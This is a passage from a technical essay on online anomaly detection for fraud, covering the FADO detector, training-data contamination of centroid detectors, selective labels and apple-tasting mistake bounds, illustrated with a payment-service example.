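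Pelckmans's third theorem allows for faults. It sums the squared distances by which the faults lie outside the inner boundary at ε − μ. If that sum stays below a fixed limit, the bound on alarms keeps the same form. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a similar result for the perceptron when no line separates the classes. The bound on mistakes becomes (r/ρ + √L)², where L is the total amount by which the inputs the perceptron got wrong fall short of the best line's margin. If r/ρ is 10, the bound is 100 when L is 0 and 225 when L is 25.

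Under the third theorem, though, the total badness must stay limited over the whole stream. Each fault adds at least μ² to the sum, so the theorem covers only streams with a limited number of faults. The payment service receives 10 bad requests a day indefinitely, so the theorem eventually stops applying to it. The guarantee would be undesirable there anyway, because its ceiling counts every alarm, including true ones, and a detector that stopped raising alarms while frauds kept arriving would be failing.

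Pelckmans tested how faults affect FADO on streams of 10,000 inputs, with 2 or 10 coordinates per input. The number of alarms rose in proportion to the number of faults, and he concluded that FADO gives useful results even when most inputs are faulty. The alarm count is weak evidence for that, because a detector that caught every fault and kept its centre in place would produce the same pattern, but one whose centre had wandered might too.

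### When the radius is unknown

Users often do not know in advance how widely normal inputs spread. For this case, Pelckmans increases the radius after each alarm and never reduces it. If the radius starts at 1 and τ is 0.1, it grows to 1.52 after one alarm, 1.93 after two and 9.3 after 40.

On the earlier inputs, this version raises two alarms and settles with its centre at 1.66 and its radius at 1.93. It correctly passes the input at 3.5, but it would also pass an input at 0, which is 3 from the true centre and so outside the true radius of 1.

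Pelckmans proves that this version, too, raises a limited number of alarms when all inputs are normal and none is too large. The growing radius guarantees this almost by itself, so the result is less reassuring than it looks. Suppose no input is further than 5 from zero. The centre only moves part of the way towards an input, so it also stays within 5 of zero, and no input can be more than 10 from the centre. After 46 alarms the radius exceeds 10, and the detector can raise no more, even if every input is fraudulent.

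Suk and Kpotufe cite earlier proofs that a learner with limited memory, reading each input once, cannot find the smallest ball around the data and must get its radius wrong by some constant factor. They add that an overly large radius lets more bad inputs through. Crammer and colleagues also offer a version that learns the radius. Their radius starts at zero and likewise can only grow, but each alarm enlarges it only as much as the latest input requires.

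### The experiments

Pelckmans first tried FADO on artificial points in a plane, with the true centre at (2, 2), a known radius and the starting centre at (0, 0). In 10,000 normal points, FADO raised 23 false alarms, and its centre finished at (2.06, 1.98). The final rule then flagged 98.3% of the abnormal points he tested it on. Pelckmans's web page for the project reports a second run that started further from the true centre, at (5, 5), and raised 40 false alarms, all within the first 494 points.

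FADO did not have to learn from any abnormal points in these runs, so they test the case without faults. The first result is good but not remarkable, because if the normal points were spread evenly over a disc of radius 1, the plain average of the first 100 would have landed about as close to the true centre. Pelckmans compared FADO with his own theoretical upper bound, not with another detector.

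As expected, FADO raised more false alarms when the margin was smaller. It raised 67 in 10,000 points when the normal points lay on a circle 0.001 inside the boundary, and 10 when the margin was 0.1. Detection after the run with the smaller margin was 99.95%, probably because points near the boundary expose even a small error in the centre. Making the margin 100 times smaller raises the theoretical upper bound by a factor of at least 10,000, but the alarms rose less than sevenfold. The number of coordinates had little effect, since points with 100 coordinates caused about 100 false alarms. That is 1% of the inputs, although the paper gives 0.1%.

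When FADO also had to learn the radius, it detected about 98% of the abnormal points for most margins, compared with a steady 100% when Pelckmans supplied the radius. The abnormal points were spread much more widely than the normal ones, so many were easy to catch. If the learned radius were too large, FADO would be more likely to miss fraud that falls just outside normal behaviour.

In the hardest test, Pelckmans joined 16 short clips of moving animals by the nineteenth-century photographer Eadweard Muybridge into a 3,330-frame video, and FADO had to detect each change of clip. It treated every frame as a point with 160,000 coordinates, one for each pixel. Pelckmans set the radius to 100 after trying one clip, of an ostrich, and kept the step length constant at 1 because the centre had to keep moving from clip to clip.

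FADO raised 1,047 alarms, on 31% of the frames (the paper prints 34%), for 15 real transitions. Most of the excess arises because each alarm moves the centre by only 1. With a radius of 100, a clip whose frames start out 165 from the centre takes about 65 alarms to learn, which is also the average number of alarms per clip. Pelckmans argues that it is fairer to count blocks of consecutive alarms, and he finds 20 to 30 of them. Even if every transition has its own block, a quarter to a half of the blocks would be spurious. That may be tolerable for sorting film footage, but an inspection team would need some way to recognise a block as a single event.

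### Whether this is exploration

Pelckmans calls FADO's learning after an alarm "exploration", but the word fits only as an analogy, because FADO's decisions do not change what it observes. If two copies of FADO ran on the same stream, one with a radius of 1 and one with a radius of 0.5, the second would raise many more alarms. Both would still receive exactly the same inputs, and neither would learn whether any of them was bad. The first copy's log would therefore be enough to work out every alarm and every step of the second without running it. By contrast, the record of a slot-machine player who only pulled the left lever contains nothing about what the right lever would have paid.

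A learner that sees the reward of every option has little need to explore. According to *Bandits with Side Observations* (2018), it can take whichever option has the best average so far, and its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays. Hostile inputs do not change how much feedback a learner gets. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, sorts online learning problems by how much feedback the environment gives and, separately, by how strongly it resists the learner. Pelckmans made FADO's environment as resistant as he could, but that does not in itself hide the results of actions not taken.

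FADO does not know the truth about its inputs, and no action it could take would reveal it. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, analyse games in which the learner never sees its own loss directly. In one of them, a spam filter must label each message "spam" or "not spam" and receives the same uninformative signal either way. They call this game hopeless because in the worst case regret grows in proportion to time whatever the filter does. In another version, the filter may also answer "don't know", which incurs a fixed loss but reveals what the message was. How fast its regret must grow then depends on the size of that loss.

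FADO has only the two uninformative actions. Its learning problem is still not hopeless, because Pelckmans assumes that normal inputs lie within one circle of the given radius, so an input's position is evidence of whether it is normal. This assumption takes the place of labels, and FADO cannot check it.

An earlier detector by Pelckmans comes closer to real exploration. *Towards an Online, Non-stochastic Approach to Fault Detection* (2014) adapts the perceptron so that a teacher checks every alarm and reports whether it was false. The detector changes its rule after a false alarm and leaves it alone after a true one. Because it gets feedback only when it raises an alarm, a designer might reasonably want a few extra alarms for the information they provide. FADO still raises alarms but has no teacher to check them.

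A problem also involves no exploration if the learner sees the correct labels whatever it does. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023), an opponent may insert its own inputs into a random stream, and the learner may answer 0, answer 1 or abstain. It receives the correct label in every round, so it gains no information by abstaining. The labels do allow much stronger guarantees. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) proves that a learner that knows the distribution of the ordinary inputs can make mistakes that grow only with the logarithm of the stream's length, while abstaining on at most two ordinary inputs on average. That guarantee covers wrong answers of both kinds, while FADO's ceiling covers only alarms.

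One possible defence of Pelckmans's description is that FADO learns only from inputs that raise an alarm, so its decisions determine which inputs shape its model. But this restriction is a design choice, since FADO has already measured the distance to every input it lets pass. A programmer could make it learn from those inputs too by changing one line, at the risk of learning from bad inputs that passed.

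FADO does have to balance how much of its current model to keep against how far to adjust to the latest input. Crammer and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Helmbold and others, describe this as a trade-off between the progress a learner makes on each round and the information it retains from previous ones. Researchers who train neural networks on one task after another call it the trade-off between stability and plasticity. According to *FIRE* (2026), too much stability makes a model resistant to new learning, while too much plasticity makes it lose what it knew.

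In FADO, the step length sets the balance between learning and stability, and each alarm shifts that balance towards stability. When the detector was new, it raised three alarms on normal inputs at a distance of 3 from its centre before it stopped flagging them. If normal behaviour moved by the same distance after 1,000 alarms, the detector would raise about 130 more before it adapted.

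## Learning from inputs that raised no alarm

FADO learns only from inputs that raise an alarm. Many adaptive detectors do the reverse. They treat every unflagged input as normal, average it into the model and discard the flagged ones. One example is *MemStream* (2021), which compares each new input with a memory of past ones. *FITNESS* (Sankararaman, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2022) lists it among the detectors that discard inputs that looked anomalous on arrival, and also lists several detectors that train on every input, flagged or not.

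Discarding flagged inputs reduces, without any inspections, contamination, meaning bad inputs in the data from which a detector learns its normal model. The payment service's detector lets through only one of the 10 bad requests a day, so discarding what it flags removes nine tenths of the contamination. But the current model then determines its own training data, so its mistakes affect what it learns next.

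### How the rule reinforces its own mistakes

The 100 good requests that the detector flags each day never enter the average, so a customer buying a wedding dress looks as strange next year as this year. If the service also sets its threshold from the requests that passed, the detector flags more good requests each day. Suppose that each night the service moves the threshold so that 1% of the requests that passed that day would lie beyond it. On the first day, 99% of good requests pass. The new threshold excludes 1% of those, so 98% pass on the second day, and so on. By day 30 the detector flags 26% of good requests, about 2,600 a day, and by day 69 it flags half of them, even though the customers have not changed.

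Missed anomalies have the opposite effect. A bad request that passes becomes an example of normal behaviour, and the next one like it gets a lower anomaly score. This can also happen to detectors without a centre, such as those that compress each input and score it by how badly they can rebuild it. *Catching Every Ripple* (2026) reports that retraining such a detector on newer data did not always help. One possible reason it gives is that a model that is too flexible also learns to rebuild anomalies.

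The rule fails completely after a sudden change. Suppose the centre is at 0, the radius is 1, and normal inputs jump from 0 to 1.5. The detector now flags and discards every input, so the centre stays at 0 until somebody intervenes. FADO would step towards the flagged inputs and eventually catch up. Sankararaman and colleagues prove a general version for a detector that averages every input it has accepted. Whatever its threshold, there is a stream with no bad inputs on which its regret, the running total of the distance between its centre and the true one, grows in proportion to time.

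### How far accepted inputs can move the centre

Suppose a detector's centre is at 0, the average of 100 past points, and its radius is 1. In the worst case, every new input lies just inside the edge on the same side. These inputs move the centre as far as any accepted input can, because the detector discards anything further out.

The first such input lies at 1. If the average weights all points so far equally, this input has a weight of 1/101 and moves the centre by about 0.01. The circle moves with it, so the next input can lie at about 1.01. The steps are 1/101, 1/102, 1/103 and so on, and after i inputs they add up to about ln(1 + i/100). The centre has therefore moved by 1 after about 172 inputs.

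If each new input instead has a fixed weight of 1/100, every step is 0.01 and the centre moves a full radius in 100 inputs. The gap between the two rules widens with distance:

| Shift of the centre | Inputs needed, growing average | Inputs needed, fixed weight of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 radii | 65 | 50 |
| 1 radius | 172 | 100 |
| 2 radii | 639 | 200 |
| 3 radii | 1,909 | 300 |

Kloft and Laskov (2012) prove both formulas in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, which extends their *Online Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact* (2010). They credit the first analysis of the growing average to Nelson and Joseph in 2006, whose result was optimistic because the number of inputs needed rises exponentially with the shift. They point out that a detector that never forgets can't adjust to legitimate change, and adjusting to such change is the main reason to learn online.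 For detectors that do forget, they conclude that the threshold alone gives no security if an opponent controls all the data.

Changing which point a fixed-size memory drops does not protect the detector. The memory can drop its oldest point, a random point or the point nearest to the new one. Dropping the nearest point keeps the memory varied, but when Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 coordinates per point, the shift still grew in proportion to the number of accepted inputs. It grew faster with more coordinates, and in high dimensions the rule did worse than the plain fixed-weight average.

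### Why a faster learner has a weaker threshold

The threshold limits how far an input may lie from the current centre. It does not limit the distance from the centre the service started with, and once the centre has moved by one radius, the detector accepts inputs up to two radii from where it began. How soon this can happen depends on the weight of each new input, which also determines how quickly the detector follows a genuine change small enough for the new inputs to pass:

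| Weight of each new input | Worst-case inputs that move the centre one radius | Normal inputs needed to cover 90% of a genuine change |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 10 | about 22 |
| 1/100 | 100 | about 230 |
| 1/1,000 | 1,000 | about 2,300 |

A slow learner is safer, but it can fall behind when normal behaviour drifts over time. Suppose all normal inputs sit at one point, which moves by 0.001 of a radius per input. If each new input has a fixed weight of 1/100, the centre stays about 0.1 radii behind, which does no harm. If the centre is instead a growing average that began with 100 points, it is a full radius behind after about 1,900 inputs. From then on, the detector flags every normal input and learns from none of them.

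Fast learning makes a detector less precise even when nothing changes and nobody is attacking, because it averages only a few points. Sankararaman and colleagues show that on steady bell-shaped data, an average of the latest 100 points is off from the true centre by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, however long the detector runs. If the detector averaged all its past data instead, this error would shrink towards zero.

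### Limiting the share of bad inputs

An opponent rarely controls all the traffic. Kloft and Laskov next suppose that each input is bad with probability ν, that the good inputs average out at the original centre, and that the detector uses a fixed weight of 1/n. If the centre has shifted by D radii, then:

1. A worst-case bad input pushes it outwards by 1/n.
2. A good input pulls it back by D/n on average.
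3. The two balance when ν = (1 − ν) × D, so the average shift never exceeds ν / (1 − ν).

The limit holds however long the stream runs:

| Share of bad inputs | Maximum average shift, in radii |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 |
| 1% | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |

The weight 1/n cancels out, so a faster learner reaches the limit sooner but does not exceed it on average. Its shift does vary more around that average. With 5% bad inputs and a weight of 1/100, the theorem's bound on the variance allows a typical deviation of about 0.07 radii, which is more than the average shift. With a weight of 1/100,000, the bound allows about 0.002. Kloft and Laskov simulated that slower detector over 500,000 inputs, and the shift followed the predicted curve closely.

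At the payment service, 0.1% of requests are bad, so contamination can shift a single model of all the traffic by only a thousandth of a radius. But the limit depends on the share of bad requests in each model's own data. If the service keeps a separate model for every shop, five fraudulent payments a day at a shop with 20 genuine ones make up 20% of that model's data, and contamination can shift the model by up to 0.25 of a radius.

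Even a small shift in the model can let attacks through. Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a research institute and tested 20 known attacks on web servers against a model of that traffic. All 20 lay less than 0.18 radii outside the boundary. According to the formula, an attacker would have needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack, to make the detector accept it. Simulations of the two extreme cases agreed with the formula. The attack predicted to need 15.2% succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%, and the one predicted to need 5.5% succeeded at 6% and failed at 4.5%.

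The limit depends on good inputs continuing to arrive and pull the centre back, so an operator should check that no single source can supply a large part of a model's data. It also depends on normal behaviour not changing. If the good inputs move, the centre correctly moves with them, but the formula no longer gives its distance from where it should be.

### Watching the false-alarm rate

The calculation so far assumes that the detector accepts every good input, however far its centre has shifted. In reality, a shifted circle leaves out some good inputs on the side it has moved away from. The detector discards them, so they no longer pull the centre back, and the shift speeds up.

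Kloft and Laskov's remedy uses the false alarms that such a shift causes. The operator sets a maximum false-alarm rate α. If the rate goes above it, the detector returns to a saved safe centre and stops updating for the time being. The average shift is then at most

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

With 5% bad inputs, the limit is 0.053 radii when α is zero, 0.058 when α is 0.5%, and 0.080 when α is 2.5%. The theorem assumes that every good input fits inside the original circle, which is only approximately true for a service with a few rare customers.

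If α is too low, ordinary fluctuations switch learning off almost permanently, and if it is too high, contamination gets in unnoticed. Kloft and Laskov chose 0.5% for the web traffic, where the detector began with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The payment service starts at 1%, so its α would have to be higher, perhaps 2%. The service would not need inspections to estimate its false-alarm rate, since nearly all of its alarms are false.

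The safeguard works badly when normal behaviour really changes. A change in how customers pay also raises the false-alarm rate, so the detector returns to its old centre and stops learning when it is out of date. Someone then has to review the alarms and decide whether to accept the new behaviour.

### Learning from recent inputs similar to the current one

A stricter filter admits only inputs that closely resemble ones the service already trusts. This keeps out more bad inputs, but it makes the problem of sudden change worse, because new behaviour does not resemble the old.

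Sankararaman and colleagues' method, also called FITNESS, compares past inputs with the current one instead. It averages the current input with the one before, then with the two before, and so on. It keeps extending this window while the average stays close to the current input, within a tolerance that tightens as the window grows. On a steady stream the window covers the whole history, which gives a precise centre. After a change, the old inputs pull the average away from the current one, so the window stays short and the centre follows the new behaviour. The method doesn't need a preset window length or a list of trusted inputs.

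The method handles genuine change better than the other filters, but its centre is imprecise for the first few inputs after a change because it has little history to average. Like the comparison of a fast and a slow model, it cannot distinguish a lasting change from a long run of similar thefts.

The guarantees cover less than the method is meant to handle. Sankararaman and colleagues prove one result for a stream with slow drift and no bad inputs, and another for a stream with no drift whose bad inputs are all far from normal. Their regret counts only errors on good inputs, so low regret, like FADO's limit on alarms, does not by itself guarantee that the detector catches any bad inputs.

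They also prove that any method's regret must grow at least in proportion to the number of bad inputs. The payment service receives 10 bad inputs every day, so no detector's regret would level off on this measure, though its error per request could be very small.

Sankararaman and colleagues tested the method on a recording of attacks on internet-connected devices, in which 16% of the inputs were anomalies. With a tree-based scoring model, the method scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The same kind of model trained offline scored 0.69, and they attribute the weak offline results on this data to the large share of anomalies. The method's performance depended heavily on the scoring model. On data from a cloud service's servers, the tree-based version scored 0.01, while a version that used a neural network scored 0.25.

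### Delaying updates

The service could also hold new inputs before learning from them. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing the training data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, and then updating the model. The delay also gives other evidence time to arrive. If a cardholder reports a payment as fraudulent in the evening, the service can remove it from the day's batch before the model learns from it.

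Another check, which Kloft and Laskov credit to Cretu and colleagues, is to train many small models on separate slices of the data and reject any input that any of them flags as anomalous. This can filter out small amounts of accidental contamination. Kloft and Laskov warn that an opponent who knows the small models could still prepare inputs that all of them accept.

With a daily delay, the model is always at least a day behind. If a fifth of the payment service's good requests changed overnight into a form that the old model flags, the staff would face about 2,000 extra false alarms before the first update. That update would help only if the service had kept the flagged requests. The model would learn a one-day change, such as a holiday sale, just after it ended.

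### Keeping a frozen reference model

The safe centre in Kloft and Laskov's remedy is a frozen reference model, a copy that the service trains on checked data and then leaves unchanged. The service can also use it to limit how far the working centre moves. If the working centre must stay within 0.2 radii of the frozen one, any input more than 1.2 radii from the frozen centre always raises an alarm, whatever share of the traffic is bad. However, the model can't fully learn a genuine change larger than 0.2 radii, so false alarms continue until a person approves a new reference.

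A service could go further and never update at all. *In a Streaming World, Should You Stand Still?* (Parrino, Ajenjo and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 detectors that learned from an initial batch and then stayed frozen with 10 that kept updating. The tests used real recordings from 17 collections, including medical, industrial and server data, and the initial batch could itself contain anomalies. The frozen detectors were 64% more accurate on average, and still 47% more accurate when they had half as much initial data. Seven of the ten worst detectors were ones that kept updating.

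This result is weaker evidence against updating than it appears. Parrino and colleagues did not measure how much contamination the updating detectors absorbed. Their main explanation is that most of the updating detectors look for single odd points, whereas many real anomalies are odd sequences. On recordings with only single-point anomalies, they found no significant difference between the best four detectors of each kind. The updating detectors' simpler designs also limit what they can represent.

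In the comparison by Parrino and colleagues, most of the updating detectors lost less accuracy than most of the frozen ones on 75 recordings with strong drift. But for three of the four kinds of drift, the best updating and best frozen detectors performed almost equally well. *Binary Anomaly Detection in Streaming IoT Traffic under Concept Drift* (2025) found a larger difference in network traffic. A frozen random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, performed poorly after the traffic changed, while the performance of an updating version dropped at first and then recovered. Random forests learn from labelled examples, though, so the updating version was not learning from its own predictions of what was normal.

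A service whose traffic alternates between a few patterns, such as weekdays and weekends, could keep a reference for each. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) compares each input with the most similar normal pattern instead of the average of all normal patterns, and reports fewer false alarms while the data moves from one pattern to another. A new pattern would still raise alarms at first.

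### Learning only from inspected cases

The strictest rule is to update the model only with inputs that a person has checked. The detector then learns only from the inputs chosen for inspection, so choosing them can involve exploration in the strict sense.

Inputs that inspectors have cleared can be more contaminated than inputs that raised no alarm. In the earlier example of fallible inspectors, the payment service's staff clear about 76 of the 109 daily alarms, and about one of the cleared requests is bad. This contamination rate of 1.2% is twelve times the rate in the raw traffic and more than 100 times the rate among requests that raised no alarm. The limit of ν / (1 − ν) does not apply to the cleared requests, because it assumes that every accepted input lies inside the circle and these all lie outside it. A model that averaged in only these requests would move towards the service's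 most unusual customers. To prevent this, the staff would have to check some ordinary requests too, or give the cleared alarms a small weight.

Inspections also limit how fast the model can follow a real change. With a weight of 1/100, the model needs about 230 verified inputs to cover 90% of a change, which takes more than two days of the staff's entire capacity. With a weight of 1/1,000, the same adjustment takes about 23 days.

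*Active Anomaly Detection via Ensembles* (2018) tests this kind of feedback in a detector made of many decision trees. The detector takes labels from an analyst and replaces some of its trees when the data drifts. The experiments on streams tested these two mechanisms together. When the data did not drift, the detector mostly kept its old trees.

*Know the Normal, Track the Attack* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that investigates suspicious activity in computer audit logs, feeding back the verdicts of a language model instead of a person. It records only high-confidence findings, to avoid carrying early mistakes forward. These go into a memory of the current case and leave the description of normal behaviour unchanged. In tests, this memory improved the system's accounts of attacks, though less than the description of normal behaviour did. The tests did not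 measure whether it would be safe to update that description in the same way. Zheng and colleagues assume that the data describing normal behaviour comes from a trusted environment, and they exclude deliberate contamination from the threats they consider.

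## Learning the truth only about flagged inputs

If the payment service updates its model only with inspected cases, and its staff inspect only alarms, the service can correct the detector when staff clear a false alarm but not when the detector misses an anomaly. A missed anomaly raises no alarm, so nobody inspects it and the detector makes the same mistake again.

This is the apple-tasting problem, which David Helmbold, Nicholas Littlestone and Philip Long studied in work published in 1992 and 2000. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes the two mistakes a packing plant can make. It can taste a good apple, which then cannot be sold, or send a bad apple to market untasted. These correspond to a false alarm and a miss.

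### How a detector gets stuck

Suppose the detector catches nine of the ten bad requests each day and always passes the tenth, a gift-card purchase of just under €50. The staff inspect every alarm, and the detector learns perfectly from what they find. After a year it raises fewer false alarms, but it has missed the gift-card fraud 365 times. Its records contain only the nine kinds of fraud it already catches, so its performance measured on those records improves every month. The learner in the two-option problem needed an unlucky draw to get stuck, but this detector gets stuck without one because its starting model is wrong.

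A service can also get stuck with a wrong model while inspecting plenty of bad inputs, if those inputs are always alike. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim it thinks most likely to be fraudulent. Each claim had two characteristics, scored from 0 to 1, that raised the chance of fraud equally. The insurer began by believing that the first mattered twice as much as the second. Over 1,000 investigations, it picked only claims that scored 1 on both.

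From those claims, the insurer could learn the combined effect of the two characteristics but not the effect of each, so it never corrected its belief about the difference. Under the model's formula, it would end up expecting fraud in 82% of claims with only the first characteristic and 62% of claims with only the second, when the true figure is 73% in each case. When the insurer instead picked claims at random, with suspicious ones more likely to be picked, it recovered the correct weights. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works, and fraud is far more common in their simulation than in real insurance.

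### Selective labels

Researchers who study courts, lenders and hospitals call the same gap in the records the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant would reoffend before trial only if the judge releases them, and a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Courts and lenders therefore learn the truth after lenient decisions, whereas the payment service learns it after strict ones. In both cases past decisions determine which outcomes are on record, which is why *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) links the problem to bandits.

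Selective labels make it hard to tell whether a new detector is better than the old one. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D’Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that wanted to test a lending program against its loan officers' past decisions. Repayment records showed who was right when the program would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, but there was no record to check when the program would have made a loan that an officer had refused.

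The payment service would have the same difficulty evaluating a new detector that flags 50 requests a day that the old one passed. The new detector would add 50 to the daily loss if all 50 requests are good, and reduce it by 2,500 if all are bad, since each miss adds 50 to the loss. The old detector's inspections cannot narrow that range, because nobody inspected any of the 50.

Statisticians often correct a biased sample by giving extra weight to the recorded cases that most resemble the unrecorded ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) that such corrections often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If nobody has ever inspected a small gift-card purchase, the data contain no similar case to weight. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest filling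 some of the gaps by relying on experts' decisions where those are consistent, which works only if the experts are right. The payment service's staff consistently let small gift-card purchases through, so the method would record the fraud among them as normal.

### How often to inspect inputs that raised no alarm

The service can find the gift-card fraud only if someone inspects some of the requests that the detector would pass. The simplest way is to pick them at random. Suppose that T requests arrive, that the staff inspect each unflagged one with probability p, and that the detector still makes M kinds of error. Suppose also that each kind keeps recurring until an inspector sees one example, after which the detector never makes that error again. If a check and a miss each cost 1:

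1. The checks cost about Tp, since nearly all of them fall on good requests.
2. Each kind of error gets through about 1/p times before a check falls on it, so the misses cost about M/p.
3. The total, Tp + M/p, is lowest when p = √(M/T). The two costs are then equal, and the total is 2√(TM).

With 10,000 requests and one kind of error, the best rate is 1% and the total cost is 200:

| Share of unflagged requests inspected | Cost of checks | Expected cost of misses | Total |
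|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2% | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The service does not need to know M precisely. If its guess is four times too high, it checks twice as often as it should, which raises the total by only 25%. A service that runs indefinitely has no T, but it can plan for one day, then two, then four, and so on. The total is then at most about 3.4 times what it would be if the service knew T in advance.

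Over a longer stream, the service can check less often. With a million requests, the best rate falls to 0.1% and the total is 2,000, or 0.2% of requests instead of 2%. Random checks are a form of epsilon-greedy exploration, whose regret generally grows as T to the power 2/3. Here it grows only as the square root of T, because one label is enough to resolve each error, whereas in a bandit problem the learner has to estimate the average of noisy rewards.

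### When a miss costs more than a check

If a miss counts c times as much as a check, the total becomes Tp + cM/p. A checking rate of √(cM/T) minimizes this total, bringing it to 2√(cTM). With c = 50, M = 1 and a single day's 10,000 requests, the service should check 7.1% of the requests it passes, which is 707 checks a day and seven times what the staff can do.

If the service plans for a year of 3.65 million requests, the best rate falls to 0.37%, or 37 checks a day, which leaves 63 inspections for about 109 alarms. By the formula, the year's cost is about 27,000, half from checks and half from misses.

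The checks are worth the money only if the missed fraud is common enough. If the gift-card fraud arrives ten times a day, a service without checks misses 3,650 cases a year, which cost it 182,500. The checks would save more than 150,000 of that. If the fraud arrives once a day, going without checks costs only 18,250 a year. Checking at 0.37% all year would cost about 23,500, of which 13,500 is for the checks and about 10,000 is for the 200 or so frauds that still get through. The formula chooses p for the worst case, in which the missed fraud arrives often enough to do the most damage, so a service that is confident its misses are rare should check less.

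### The published bound

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long proved a more general version of this result, which Raman and colleagues restate with a proof. It starts from any deterministic detector, meaning one that does not randomise, that would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses if it learned the truth about every input. The new detector flags everything the original would flag, plus a random share √(M₋/T) of the rest. It passes only the flagged inputs, with their labels, to the original detector to learn from. In the realisable case, where some rule makes no errors, its expected number of mistakes is at most

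M₊ + 2√(TM₋)

The M₊ term covers the original detector's false alarms, all of which lead to inspections. Random flags on good inputs add at most √(TM₋), and misses add slightly less than that. The bound therefore matches the calculation above, with M₋ as the number of errors that only random checks can find.

The original detector now receives only part of the stream, and its own decisions help determine which part. Its mistake bound still holds because it applies to any sequence of inputs, including one with some inputs removed. A guarantee that assumes inputs are drawn at random from a fixed source might not hold after this selection.

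The perceptron in the earlier example makes at most 100 mistakes under full feedback. If up to 100 of them could be misses, the random rate over 10,000 inputs is 10%, and the bound rises to 2,100 mistakes. Over a million inputs, the rate is 1% and the bound is 20,100. The bound now grows with the number of inputs, but less than proportionally.

In this bound, a possible false alarm counts once, while each possible miss adds to a term that grows as the stream gets longer. A designer should therefore prefer an original detector that tends toward false alarms rather than misses.

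### Three growth rates

How far a designer can go in this direction depends on the class of rules the detector is learning from. Raman and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call the effective width. Consider a detector with full feedback and a class of rules, one of which makes no errors. The effective width is one more than the fewest misses the detector must risk to keep its false alarms below a fixed ceiling. The width determines how fast mistakes grow under apple tasting:

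| Effective width | Growth of mistakes over T inputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Constant | Any finite list of rules |
| 2 or more, but finite | √T | Exactly one bad input among infinitely many |
| Infinite | T | Every payment above some amount is bad, and the amount can be any real number |

If the list of candidate rules is finite and one of them is errorless, the detector can flag every input that is classified as bad by any rule not yet proven wrong. It never misses a bad input, because the errorless rule is never eliminated, and each false alarm eliminates at least one other rule. With 1,000 rules, the detector therefore makes at most 999 mistakes over any stream, without random checks. HALFADO used the same principle to choose transactions for inspection.

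A constant limit on mistakes can still be too large to be useful. With a million rules, this cautious detector could make 999,999 false alarms. A detector that follows the majority of the surviving rules makes at most 19 mistakes under full feedback, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those rules. With random checks added, its expected number of mistakes over 10,000 inputs is below 900. At 10,000 requests a day, the cautious detector's limit would take about 3,600 years to become the lower of the two.

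The case of one bad input among infinitely many shows where the square root comes from. Under full feedback, the detector passes everything, misses the bad input once and recognises it from then on. Under apple tasting, an opponent can send 100 different inputs, each repeated 100 times in a row. If the detector flags every input at least once, it makes up to 100 false alarms. If it never flags one of them, the opponent can make that the bad one and cause 100 misses. Randomising which inputs to flag can reduce the number of mistakes, but not below the order of √T. For this class over 10,000 inputs, Raman and colleagues give a lower bound of about 12 and an upper bound of about 201.

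The direction of the rule also matters. If every input except one is bad, the detector can flag everything and make only one mistake, with or without full feedback.

Raman and colleagues show that if a class has infinite effective width, a detector cannot learn it even with full feedback. For example, if the cut-off between good and bad payments can be any real number, an opponent can always pick an amount between the largest payment known to be good and the smallest known to be bad. The labels so far give no information about that amount, so the detector can only guess. Seeing only the flagged labels slows learning but never makes a learnable class unlearnable.

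### When no rule is free of errors

Honest and fraudulent payments can look identical, so in practice every rule makes some errors. A detector is therefore judged by its regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule. Raman and colleagues prove that the best achievable regret lies between √(LT/8) and 3√(LT ln T). Here L is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best deterministic detector under full feedback when one of the rules makes no errors.

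With full feedback, regret in the noisy case also grows as √(LT). Missing labels therefore increase regret by at most a factor of about √(ln T), which is about 3 for 10,000 inputs. In the errorless case, they could turn one mistake into hundreds. The difference is smaller with noise because even a detector that sees every label needs many examples to distinguish a good rule from a slightly worse one.

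Raman and colleagues' algorithm gives each rule a weight and works as follows:

1. It flags an input with a probability close to the weighted share of rules that would flag it, and never below a small floor.
2. If it flags the input, it sees the label and reduces the weight of each rule that was wrong.
3. The reduction is larger if the input had little chance of an alarm, to make up for similar inputs that passed unseen.

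With 1,000 rules and 10,000 inputs, the floor is 1.9% and the bound on regret is 788 extra mistakes. This guarantee has little value for the payment service, because a detector that never raised an alarm would make only 10 mistakes on a day's 10,000 requests, all of them misses. With bad requests at 0.1% of the traffic, the bound stays above the total number of bad requests for the first 62 million requests, or 17 years. The guarantee also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but the service loses 50 times as much on a miss.

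### A Bayesian version

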